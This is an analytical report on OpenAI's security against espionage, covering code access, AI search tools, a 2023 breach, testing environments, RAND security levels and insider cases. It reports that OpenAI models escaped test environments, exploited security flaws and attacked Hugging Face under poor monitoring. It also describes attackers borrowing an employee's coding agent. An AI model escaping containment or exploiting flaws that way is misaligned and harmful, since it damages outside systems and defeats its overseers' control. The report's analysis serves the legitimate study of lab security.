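Reuters noted that the monorepo's density may once have deterred attackers. This protection was real, though accidental. Someone who copied a large company's code would find thousands of files with unhelpful names, and much of the information needed to understand them would be known only to its engineers. A foreign intelligence service would have needed specialists to work through the code, perhaps for months, and they could easily have missed the important part.

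A coding agent does much of that work. If asked how a company schedules its training runs, for example, it searches the code for likely terms, opens the files it finds, follows their references to other files and writes an explanation. Engineers use agents this way every day on code they have never seen. Avakian told Plumb that agents can navigate code much faster than a human attacker searching by hand for the important parts.

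A spy with a copy of the repository could also question an agent about it on a computer abroad, for as long as necessary, without leaving any further trace in OpenAI's logs. An old copy becomes more useful as agents improve. In 2026, an agent might be able to explain code that someone stole in 2023 and couldn't understand.

Agents inside the company create a different risk because they work with their users' access. In June, Constantin (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that 98% of its employees used Codex agents, and pointed out that all the data came from the company. Many of those employees may have no access to the code, but an intruder who takes over the account of someone who does may also get an agent already connected to the repository, as Hacktron did. Hacktron's researchers said that what they could theoretically have reached was "huge, including GitHub, Slack and emails", since people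 connect such services to Codex and ChatGPT.

An internal AI search tool raises a similar problem with ordinary documents, because it typically answers a plain-language question by combining what it finds across the company's files and messages. A calendar entry, a room booking and a travel note may each be harmless but can together show when a particular executive will meet a particular minister. Before these tools, an employee who wanted that answer had to know where to look or ask colleagues, who might have wondered why. Alfozan's alleged searches about executives and Saudi ministers are an example of this kind of question.

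Such a tool adds more danger if it shows employees documents they do not have permission to open. If it shows only documents they could already open, the underlying fault is that too many people had access to too many documents, and the tool makes that fault easier to exploit. Public accounts do not make clear which documents OpenAI's tool could draw on.

People tend to type what they want to know into AI search, so a log of their questions is much better evidence of intent than a list of opened files. Prosecutors have used the alleged queries as evidence of intent. But the log only helps the defender if somebody reads it in time, and the public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI noticed these queries before it found the recorder.

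### Research documentation, and the theft of 2023

Research notes can be worth more to a spy than code. Code shows what a company does now, but notes and discussions also explain why and record failed experiments that a rival would otherwise have to pay to repeat.

According to all five of Reuters' sources, OpenAI used to keep much of this documentation on GitHub and Slack, a workplace chat service, and some employees worried that "motivated actors" could find crucial information there. Chat services are convenient for research because a newcomer can search years of discussion in the channels open to all staff, but an intruder with a single employee's account can do the same. Reuters did not report how many channels were open to everyone or how sensitive their contents were.

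This is also the part of the criticism that OpenAI most readily accepts was true in the past. The company and one of the five sources, a critic, both said it has since restricted access to sensitive work, but neither said when it did so or what happened to the old messages.

A hacker had already stolen research secrets from OpenAI before these reports. Early in 2023, the hacker entered the company's internal messaging system and took details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and there is no sign of stolen model weights.

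OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach but decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, because they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to any foreign state. The company did not inform the FBI.

OpenAI may well be right that the thief was a private hacker. But the company reached that conclusion itself and did not bring in the FBI, the agency best placed to check it. A private hacker can also sell stolen material to a state, so the thief's identity doesn't fully settle where the details went.

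A private hacker is a more worrying explanation than a foreign intelligence service because it suggests OpenAI was easier to breach. If a foreign service had broken in, OpenAI could say that few companies can withstand one, but the hacker was an individual with no state behind him. However, the incident is more than three years old, and OpenAI has reportedly tightened its controls since, so it is much better evidence about the company's security in 2023 than in 2026.

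### The tools for testing models

The third weakness is the hardest to judge, partly because the rewrites of the Reuters report describe it differently. Radar Digital reported that researchers' changes to internal testing tools did not always go through regular security reviews. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI did not regularly review the environments in which it tests models. These are different problems, because a company could inspect every change but never the system as a whole, or inspect the whole system twice a year while unsafe changes went in every week.

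A testing tool gives a model a set of tasks, runs the answers or code it produces, and scores the results. The tool needs access to the model, which is often unreleased, and to computers that can run whatever the model writes. Researchers constantly change these tools because a new model needs new tests. In a security review, someone other than the author looks for mistakes such as a password left in the code or a network connection that should be closed.

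A spy who found such a mistake might see test results for an unreleased model, which would show a rival how far ahead OpenAI was. With luck, the spy might also be able to question the model itself. The worst case is a testing tool that holds credentials for the systems where the weights are stored. Reuters' sources, as the rewrites present them, did not claim that OpenAI's tools held such credentials, so this possibility is only a reason to review the tools.

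OpenAI has replied that its internal tools now get regular reviews. The "now" sounds like a partial admission that they did not always get them. OpenAI has not said how often the reviews take place, which matters because code changes quickly. Anthropic's 30,000 merged changes a day would come to about 2.7 million in the 90 days between quarterly reviews. OpenAI's figures may be quite different, and only some of the changes would affect testing tools, but a periodic review can't replace a check on each risky change.

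In the containment failure of July 2026, the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment. That makes complaints about the security of testing more believable, but it doesn't confirm the claim about spies, because an environment that fails to contain a model may still keep intruders out. It's also unclear whether the tools Reuters' sources meant were the ones involved in July.

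### What least privilege would cost

The standard advice for all three complaints is least privilege. Avakian recommends giving an AI agent its own identity instead of a borrowed employee login, credentials that expire quickly, and the narrowest permissions that still let it work. An agent that only needs to read code should not be able to change it. He tells security chiefs to check what the credential can reach before they worry about the agent.

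This rule is hard to apply to research because researchers often don't know in advance what they will need. A researcher trying to find out why a model got worse at arithmetic may have to look at the training data, then the code that feeds it in, and then a change another team made last month. That might take an afternoon if everything is open, but it could take a week if each step needs permission from a different owner, and some researchers would give up and guess.

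The Reuters report partly supports OpenAI's side of this trade-off. According to EconoTimes, Reuters's sources said that added controls could take up engineering time and slow work, while Reuters noted that comparatively open research practices help the companies recruit staff and encourage creative work. Restricting access would also make coding agents less useful, because they, like staff, work better when they can see how everything fits together.

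These drawbacks are a good argument against restricting access to everything, but a weaker one against restricting access to a few things, such as the methods a competitor would pay most for. A billing engineer loses little by being unable to read them. OpenAI's use of separate repositories suggests it accepts this, so the practical dispute is over how many projects it should have restricted and how early. Even if competition explains the delay, the delay may still have left secrets exposed.

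### Weights, research secrets and the RAND levels

Public discussion of espionage against frontier labs has centred on model weights, because a thief who has them has a working model. But weights are easier to guard than research secrets. Most employees don't need the weight files themselves, so a company can keep them in a few places. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, also takes up two terabytes, and a company can limit how much data leaves the systems that hold it. Such limits are less useful for protecting a good research idea, which fits on one page or in an engineer's memory.

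Stolen weights also lose value as newer models come out. A stolen model may be among the best in the world for some months, while knowing how OpenAI trains its models could help a rival build several generations of its own.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the think tank RAND, sets out the best-known scale for this kind of protection. The scale covers only weights and has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

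| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
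| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Protecting against foreign spies therefore requires at least level 4, and level 5 if a powerful state makes a lab its priority. RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and planning for insider threats. RAND concluded that stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

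Anthropic also fell short of that standard. When it introduced stronger protection for its model weights in May 2025, its policy listed criminal groups and corporate spies among the attackers it aimed to stop, but excluded states that targeted the company specifically with new methods or compromised insiders. Anthropic therefore did not expect to keep out a determined state. Both companies have had time to improve since, but outsiders cannot tell with much confidence where either falls on the scale today.

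Hacktron's attack gives a rough idea of how well OpenAI's code was protected in July 2026. Three people spent about three days on it and little more than the price of their software. RAND's level 2 describes a single attacker working for several weeks, and the team's roughly nine working days and small costs fall within that limit. The comparison is a bit unfair to OpenAI because the team did not go after model weights, and because RAND measured attackers in human working time, whereas Claude did work that would previously have needed an expert. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, who reviewed Hacktron's report, said that until the previous year only a few thousand people had the skill to find flaws like these, and that AI agents are now making it possible for less skilled people.

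If Saxe is right, RAND's table is out of date. A budget that bought a level 2 attack in 2024 may now buy something closer to level 3, so a lab that has changed nothing since then would be less secure. Defenders can use the same models, as OpenAI says it is doing with Cathedral Systems, but they have to find and fix most of the flaws because an attacker needs only a few that work together.

### Weakness, breach and theft

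Three people described a security gap involving testing tools. OpenAI says it has closed the gap, and there is no public evidence that a spy used it. Documentation on GitHub also raised concern, but there is no public evidence that a spy used that either.

The monorepo complaint concerns an actual breach, because Hacktron got in. The researchers meant no harm and OpenAI found only limited reads, so this does not amount to theft. But it shows that in July 2026 a small team could reach the company's main code, and a foreign intelligence service has far more people and money than Hacktron.

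The only reported theft is the 2023 intrusion. It involved research secrets and came through the internal messaging that staff worried about, and OpenAI attributed it to a private individual. The evidence supports the premise that some of OpenAI's research secrets were too easy to reach, at least in 2023 and again in July 2026. It gives much less support to the same claim about weights, and it does not prove that a foreign state took secrets or weights. The lack of proof should reassure OpenAI's defenders only a little, because a competent spy would try to leave none.

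## Whether OpenAI put speed ahead of security

Critics who say OpenAI neglected the risk of espionage for the sake of the AI race are also claiming that management knew about the problem and chose to move fast anyway. Weak controls alone would not prove that, because a fast-growing company can leave its secrets exposed when nobody thinks about protecting them, or when its managers try and do it badly.

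There is good evidence that management knew about the security problems. The evidence that it chose speed over security is patchier, and where spying is concerned, it is mostly what staff concluded after talking to their bosses.

### The warnings and the Aschenbrenner memo

Reuters did not name the leaders whom staff reportedly warned or say when the conversations took place. The best-documented warning about foreign spies comes from a former employee who has put his name to it.

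Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to keep future AI systems safe. He gave his account in a June 2024 podcast interview, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or "key algorithmic secrets". He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of members of the leadership, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, he said, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Human resources then gave him a formal warning.

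If this is right, by early 2024 at the latest some of OpenAI's leaders had read a colleague's warning that foreign actors could steal the company's most valuable secrets. The warning was directly about espionage and close to what Reuters' sources said staff had argued. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI representative, said in July 2024 that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but disagreed with many of his claims, including his description of its security. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether he was right.

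Aschenbrenner's account also helps OpenAI a little. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," he said. He heard this secondhand, but if it's true, the directors took the warning seriously enough to press management. The charge that OpenAI put speed ahead of security depends most on what management did next, but his account is mainly about what happened to him.

The accounts also conflict on dates. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report on the theft of early 2023, places the memo to the board after that theft. CryptoSlate quoted Bourgeois as saying that OpenAI had addressed the incident and shared it with the board before Aschenbrenner "joined the company". But Aschenbrenner said the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo, when he already worked there. If both sides have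 their dates right, they are describing different incidents, and OpenAI had a second serious one. It's at least as likely that someone misremembered, or that Aschenbrenner called a smaller incident "major". A second incident would be more important than anything in the argument over his dismissal, but the possibility has had much less attention.

### Why OpenAI dismissed him

Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. They cited one person with knowledge of the situation.

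Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document on safety and security measures that he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that the company had already published much the same timeline. He also said OpenAI told him explicitly that the security memo was a major reason it fired him, and the reason it didn't just warn him again. Bourgeois said Aschenbrenner's concerns did not lead to his departure.

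Aschenbrenner said that before OpenAI dismissed him, a lawyer asked him about his loyalty to the company and what he had been doing when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Leaking, the memo and office politics could all have played a part in the dismissal, and outsiders have no good way to weigh them.

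Even his own account doesn't show that OpenAI preferred speed, because managers could have been angry that he went over their heads to the board and still agreed with his memo. The episode is still indirectly relevant to the charge, since employees who see a colleague punished for giving a warning are less likely to give one themselves. In the week of his interview, a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger protection for whistleblowers and said that many of them feared retaliation. The same fear may explain why Reuters' five sources stayed anonymous in 2026, which makes their anonymity a slightly weaker reason to doubt them.

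### Tests that had to stay on schedule

The strongest evidence that OpenAI chose speed over security is an exchange that The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026. Two employees complained that models were poorly monitored during tests, and executives answered that the tests had to keep to the release schedule.

The executives reportedly answered these employees and gave the schedule as their reason. That is a more serious accusation than the headline's claim that OpenAI "ignored" them, since ignoring an email can be an oversight. It also comes much closer to alleging a deliberate decision than anything in the Reuters report, where the sources mostly describe conclusions that staff drew for themselves.

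The evidence has gaps. The Times says it saw messages in which the employees raised their worries, and it describes "exchanges" with executives, but it doesn't quote the executives' reply. A release date can come from promises to customers or investors as easily as from fear of Google. The request was about containment, so the emails don't show how the same executives would have treated a warning about spies.

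The executives' best defence is that they misjudged the danger. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in August that the attack on Hugging Face showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". If executives thought the models could do little harm, keeping to the schedule was an ordinary business judgement that turned out badly. But two employees had emailed them months earlier to warn that the monitoring was inadequate. Brockman does not discuss those emails in *The Defender's Window*, and they became public a month later.

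OpenAI has conceded part of the point in its technical report on the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. Carrying on after seeing a sign is closer to what the critics allege than missing one, which is carelessness. It would help to know which signs OpenAI noticed and who decided to carry on despite them.

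Outside researchers whose reports of flaws OpenAI at first disregarded, along with some employees, told The New York Times that the company had a pattern of not making security a priority, well beyond the testing of models. A spy could have used the same flaws. But a slow or dismissive first reply to a bug report can have many causes. Large companies receive many worthless reports, and the first person to read them is rarely an executive deciding how to balance security against competition with Anthropic. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an AI-generated summary published with The Straits Times's reprint of the article. Hacktron, the startup whose researchers reached OpenAI's code in July, got a confirmed fix within about 14 hours, which supports OpenAI's claim, but the accounts of the researchers who spoke to The New York Times contradict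 it.

### What staff and former staff made of it

Some staff concluded from their talks with management that rivals mattered more than security, which is evidence of the motive they perceived. An employee whose proposal has just failed may well blame the boss's priorities, and may well be right. But a manager in the same meeting might have thought the proposal was expensive, badly designed, or less urgent than another security project the employee knew nothing about.

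Proving that OpenAI put speed ahead of security would require a record of that choice, such as a budget request for better access controls that an executive turned down because it would delay a model, or minutes in which the board discussed the risk from foreign states and put off acting on it. The emails in the Times are such a record for model testing, but nobody has published one about espionage.

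Will DePue, the former researcher whom Reuters quoted, gave a broader explanation in his post on X. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and that it is "more important to them to move fast than to be secure", even when the threat comes from America's greatest adversaries. Reuters did not say when he wrote this, so the post may not be a reaction to the recorder. The word "can't" implies a race so close that anyone who slows down loses, which is a claim about the whole industry. If he is right, OpenAI's managers may have behaved much as their counterparts at Google or Anthropic would have.

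Other named critics were responding to different events. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security criticised OpenAI's priorities in September, before anyone had found the recorder. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned over safety concerns and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants. Constantin (2026) reported this in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* on 3 October, ten days before the recorder case became public. Both men's criticisms support the general claim that OpenAI was moving too fast, but neither man was talking about foreign spies.

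### OpenAI's case

Asked about the employees' view that management had not acted, OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, pointed to the company's heavy investment in security and to recent actions that she said showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". She did not say what leaders had done with the earlier warnings.

OpenAI had been making a similar argument for years. In 2024 its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company "started investing in security years before ChatGPT". OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI*, from 2025, described hardware-backed protections and "zero-trust" architecture, which checks every request, even those from inside the company's own network. The company was also hiring security engineers. Together with the reported clampdown after DeepSeek's release in January 2025, this makes it hard to believe that OpenAI did nothing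 about spies. It may still have done too little, because the threat can grow faster than even a large security budget.

OpenAI's best evidence that it did not put speed ahead of security is from 2026, when it reported setting other work aside for security. In *The defender’s window is closing*, the company said it had declared an internal "code red" and moved more than 250 people from its security, research and product teams into a security sprint that "takes precedence over everything except critical business operations". They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

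How much product work OpenAI gave up depends partly on whether a quarter of its production engineers worked on security, as Reuters' source said, or a quarter of its product engineers, as EconoTimes reported from OpenAI's post of 2 November. At many technology companies, production engineers keep live services running, so security work is already close to their job. Product engineers build the features that customers pay for, so moving a quarter of them would directly slow the part of the business that competes with Google and Anthropic. "Product" is probably right, because the figure came from the company and because Thibault Sottiaux, who reportedly moved the engineers, oversees product development. The count of 250 doesn't show which term is correct, because it included security staff and researchers.

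OpenAI announced its next sprint on 2 November. Researchers from Cathedral Systems will work alongside OpenAI's teams, using its models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, said in OpenAI's announcement that the company was "setting an important example". His is one of the few named verdicts from November, and OpenAI had just made his firm a partner.

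OpenAI also raised its bug bounties, the rewards it pays outsiders who report flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported the new maximum, which applies to exceptional critical findings. Few reports will earn it, but it is about 26 times the $6,500 that Hacktron received. That payment seems very low for what Hacktron found, and the new maximum suggests that OpenAI came to agree.

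### Whether reform confirms the earlier neglect

OpenAI took hundreds of people off other work for its 2026 reforms. Its defenders can cite this as evidence that the company was not indifferent to security, while its critics can argue that good security would have made the reassignment unnecessary.

The security sprint doesn't do much to show whether OpenAI put speed ahead of security, because the company would have had reason to run one either way. OpenAI says the threat changed. AI agents can now search for flaws for long periods, remember what they learn and combine several small weaknesses into a serious attack, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Even a careful company would need to recheck its systems in response, but a careless one would also do so after its models had attacked someone else's servers and the attack had made news worldwide.

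The sprint's findings are more informative. If the threat had simply changed, OpenAI should have found mostly subtle flaws that earlier tools and people could not have caught. If the company had neglected security, it should have found old, basic problems, including some it already knew about.

OpenAI's description of the work gives some support to both accounts. It used its latest models to find vulnerabilities, which fits the first. But it also began by making an inventory of its own systems, and had to gather "existing findings" into a shared backlog. Early in the sprint, people still had to track down the team responsible for a flawed system. An inventory, a shared backlog and a clear record of who is responsible for what are basic things for a company to have, and their absence suggests that OpenAI had grown faster than it could keep track of its systems. That fits what Reuters' sources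 said much better than Widmann's account of a programme working as intended.

It is less clear what the 53 issues closed on the first day show. Critics could ask why nobody had fixed these urgent problems the week before if they took only a day. One innocent explanation is that AI agents wrote all the patches, which they could not have done so quickly a year earlier. Some of the issues may also have been only hours old. OpenAI admits that its early severity labels were too broad, so some "urgent" issues may have been minor, and it later found that 37% of its findings were duplicates. Publishing how long each of the 53 had been open would do more to settle the argument than another statement about investment.

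The timing is also awkward for OpenAI. Staff had reportedly warned about access to secrets since before late 2022, but the biggest known shift of engineers came only in August 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, a public embarrassment caused by OpenAI's own models. Brockman wrote that month that the attack had added urgency to security work already under way. Management may have had good reasons not to act on that scale earlier, but it evidently could move engineers when it wanted to.

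The sprint was also mainly a search for software flaws. Fixing them helps against an intruder like Hacktron, who needs a flaw to get in, but it does little about the complaint that too many employees could read too much, because patching a service doesn't limit what an employee with a valid login is allowed to open. Brockman named least privilege among OpenAI's principles and wrote that the company uses AI tools to look for accounts with more access than they should have. OpenAI has published numbers for the flaws it fixed, but not for how many people lost access to code they did not need.

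The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was writing about the runaway agents in *What Happened* in August, but his verdict still seems about right. He described a "stunning cascade" of failures at OpenAI, including a failure of ordinary computer security, and said there had been no meaningful supervision of the models in the first place. He also called the company's response expensive and meaningful. He put the computing costs of the first investigation at about $7 million, but thought the greater burden would be the work of teams that dropped everything to fix problems and the continuing need for new precautions. OpenAI had also delayed its next major model, Astra, which some reports said was due out the following week. If those reports were right, the delay is a documented case of OpenAI giving up speed for safety just before a major release. But like the emails in the Times, it concerns dangerous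 models, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI would also give up speed to stop a spy.

### What security costs a lab

Reuters said tighter security would take engineers' time, slow research, make hiring harder and possibly cause trouble for the stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

Security measures slow a lab most visibly by taking up engineers' time. Someone who spends a month dividing up a code repository doesn't spend it on the next model. The effect on research is more spread out. If forty researchers each wait half a day a week for permission to see something, the lab loses the equivalent of four full-time researchers, even though no one decided to accept that loss. Hiring suffers too, because many good researchers like to see what their colleagues are working on and can go to a more open rival.

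The listing's effect on security is less clear, because it gives managers a reason to avoid slow controls and also a reason to avoid a disaster. Investors want growth, so a delayed product is bad news just before a sale of shares. But a US company that sells shares to the public must also tell buyers about serious risks, and a theft of its main technology would be among the most serious. Managers will probably worry more about the delay, because it is certain and the theft may never happen.

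A simple model with invented numbers shows how these pressures can add up. Suppose a lab is 6 months ahead of its nearest foreign rival. Strong security controls would slow it by 1.2 months, and a theft would let the rival catch up completely. The chance of a theft is 10% with the controls and some higher number, p, without them.

Without controls, the lab keeps its 6-month lead unless there is a theft, so if the chance of theft is p, its expected lead is 6 × (1 − p) months. With controls, its lead is only 4.8 months, but it has a 90% chance of keeping it, so its expected lead is 4.8 × 0.9 = 4.32 months. The two are equal when p = 1 − 4.32 ÷ 6 = 28%. If the lab thinks the chance of theft without controls is lower than that, it should expect the controls to shorten its lead.

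| Chance of theft without controls | Expected lead without controls | Expected lead with controls | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 months | 4.32 months | No controls |
| 20% | 4.8 months | 4.32 months | No controls |
| 28% | 4.32 months | 4.32 months | No difference |
| 40% | 3.6 months | 4.32 months | Controls |
| 60% | 2.4 months | 4.32 months | Controls |

On these numbers, a lab could therefore believe there was a one-in-five chance of losing everything to a foreign state and still rationally forgo the controls. A closer race makes this worse. With a lead of only 2 months and the same controls, the break-even chance of theft rises to 64%, because the 1.2-month delay is now more than half of the lead.

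If the lab measures its lead against domestic rivals instead, foreign theft does not change the lead, because a foreign government that steals the lab's secrets does not pass them on to those rivals. Security controls shorten that lead from 6 months to 4.8 whatever the chance of theft, so by this measure no level of foreign threat would justify them.

In reporting what staff had concluded, Reuters named two rivals, Google and Anthropic, both American. If management judged itself mainly against those two, protection against foreign spies would have looked like a waste of time even to executives who believed every warning they received. This explanation is more plausible than one in which OpenAI's leaders didn't understand the danger or didn't care about it, and it also fits DePue's "can't". If so, one remedy would be to require all domestic labs to adopt the same controls. Each would lose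 the same 1.2 months, so none would fall behind another.

The model omits many factors, some of which favour less security. For instance, a theft rarely wipes out a lab's whole lead. If it wiped out only half, the break-even chance in the first example would rise from 28% to 48%.

Most of the other factors the model omits favour more security. The same controls keep out criminals and competitors as well as foreign states. A lab can suffer several thefts, and it can also lose customers if one becomes public. Foreign companies compete for the same users as American ones, so a lab that ignores them misjudges its lead. OpenAI reportedly sped up its security overhaul after DeepSeek's release, which suggests that its managers count at least one foreign company as a rival. The model also treats security as a single package that delays the lab by 1.2 months, although a lab could protect its most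 valuable methods with a much shorter delay. If the delay were 0.3 months with the same protection, the break-even chance would fall to 14.5%.

The largest omission from the lab's calculation is the harm to everybody else. If a hostile state gets a powerful AI system years early, most of the damage falls on people who own no shares in the lab. Widmann called the protection of OpenAI's technology "a matter of national importance". If she is right, a level of security that makes sense for OpenAI can still be too low for the country.

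OpenAI's newest stated goal could worsen the conflict between speed and security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, reported on 4 December that a memo from Brockman had made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure before a listing planned for 2027, amid reports that its sales growth had stalled. Discounting treats later money as worth less. At a hypothetical rate of 20% a year, a theft that costs $100 million in sales three years from now counts as a loss of about $58 million today, while sales lost this quarter because security work caused a delay count almost in full. The memo came after all the disputed decisions, so it can't explain them. But an engineer who asks in 2027 for a month to tighten access to research secrets will have to persuade managers who are working to that measure.

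## The argument over insiders, foreign staff and vetting

After Alfozan's arrest in October 2026, OpenAI's critics wanted different remedies. Some called for tighter limits on what any employee can access, while others worried mainly about foreign staff. Some people in the industry, including a member of OpenAI's national security team, had been asking for more foreign recruits.

Most of this argument was a response to the recorder case. The staff complaints in the later Reuters report were about access rather than hiring, so they support the first group's position more than the second's.

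### Who argued what

On 14 October, the day after the charge became public, the government technology site Nextgov published *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), which reported researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. This is again the principle of least privilege, which applies to everyone regardless of nationality.

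A day later, the conservative site HotAir focused on nationality. Sexton's (2026) headline, *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*, presupposes that some are. The page's summary also refers to OpenAI uncovering a "spy", although Alfozan was charged with illegal interception.

The same day, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reported in The Washington Post that some tech leaders see Silicon Valley's reliance on foreign talent as a national security risk. Other executives have argued that the US can win the AI race only by recruiting more people from around the world. In April, six months before the arrest, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had described foreign hires as a "national strategic asset" and called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them. OpenAI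 would benefit from easier hiring, which is a reason to check her argument but not to dismiss it.

A lab could follow both the researchers' advice and Mulligan's by hiring from any country and giving each person very little access. Mulligan's direct disagreement is with anyone who wants to keep foreign staff out.

### A green card and ten years in the country

Alfozan is a hard case for screening. He had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and been invited to speak at Stanford. When OpenAI hired him for a mid-level job, he had lived in the US for more than a decade and held a green card.

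A background check would have found a record that most labs want, along with his part-time role at a venture capital fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology and some of his other Saudi connections. Bhutia (2026), in *Espionage Comes For AI*, listed several of these connections on 15 October and pointed out that none proves he was working for a foreign government. Many honest engineers have relatives, investments or old colleagues in the country they came from.

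A limit on foreign staff might not have applied to Alfozan. US export rules restrict the controlled technology a company may show to foreign employees, but they don't count permanent residents as foreign. To exclude him, a lab would have to treat permanent residents as foreigners. Employment law also limits a company's ability to reject people over citizenship or national origin.

Mulligan's proposal would not have helped either, because Alfozan's right to stay was already secure, and prosecutors say he was planning to move to Riyadh anyway. Citizenship would arguably make more difference to people whose right to stay is insecure, by removing a reason to keep a way home open.

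Access limits would help somewhat more. If the allegations are true, OpenAI could have made his task harder by stopping its internal AI tool from telling a mid-level engineer about executives' travel. But prosecutors say he also got into the conference room, which he had no authority to enter, and access rules are of little use if they aren't enforced.

### Linwei Ding, whose motive came later

The Ding case shows a limit of vetting people when they are hired, which cannot detect a motive that develops later. Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in May 2019. According to prosecutors, he began stealing its secrets three years later, when an early-stage Chinese company was courting him.

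A lab therefore has to keep watching people after it hires them. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in staff activity and document access. Ding still took thousands of pages about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models before Google detected and reported the theft.

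In January a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The U.S. Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced that verdict, but the press release is now partly out of date. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven counts of economic espionage because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The seven counts of trade secret theft stand.

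On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

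Ding's nationality partly supports the people who worry about foreign staff, because a Chinese company is more likely to court an engineer who speaks Chinese and might want to move back. A Saudi royal allegedly courted Alfozan in much the same way. These cases give labs a reason to ask individual employees about outside job offers and business interests, but they don't show that most people with foreign ties would steal anything.

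### Citizens and false names

Ahmad Abouammo, one of the Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia, was a US citizen. He managed media partnerships for the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015, and Collins explained on SCOTUSblog that the job gave him a tool for looking up users' private details. He received $300,000, according to The Center Square, for helping a senior Saudi official track dissidents, which is less than AI companies now pay some counterintelligence staff in a year.

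A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. An appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024) reported. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had brought one of the charges, over a false invoice, in the wrong place, but it didn't clear him of spying.

Abouammo was already a citizen, so neither a limit on foreign staff nor a faster path to citizenship would have made a difference. Restricting his access to users' private details might well have stopped him. Someone who arranges partnerships with broadcasters and celebrities probably doesn't need those details, so Twitter could have withheld the tool with little effect on his work.

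Chenguang Gong, an engineer with US and Chinese citizenship, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, including designs for detecting missile launches. The U.S. Justice Department announced a sentence of 46 months, nearly four times Ding's. A US citizenship requirement alone would not have excluded him.

Applicants with false identities defeat a nationality test more directly, because they can claim whichever nationality the lab prefers. In a filing before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. A ban on foreign staff would give an impostor another reason to pose as an American. Checking documents in person helps more than a ban, though applicants may present forged ones. Limiting what new employees can access reduces the damage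 if the check fails.

### The man who followed Palantir's staff

Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, is accused of spying on a company that never employed him. On 18 November the Justice Department announced his indictment on four charges. Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, lists them as conspiring to act as a Russian agent, acting as one without notifying the attorney general, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. The indictment doesn't name the company, but the description fits Palantir, a defence and software firm whose products Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. Prosecutors say Russia targeted the company's employees because of that help to Ukraine (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’*, 2026).

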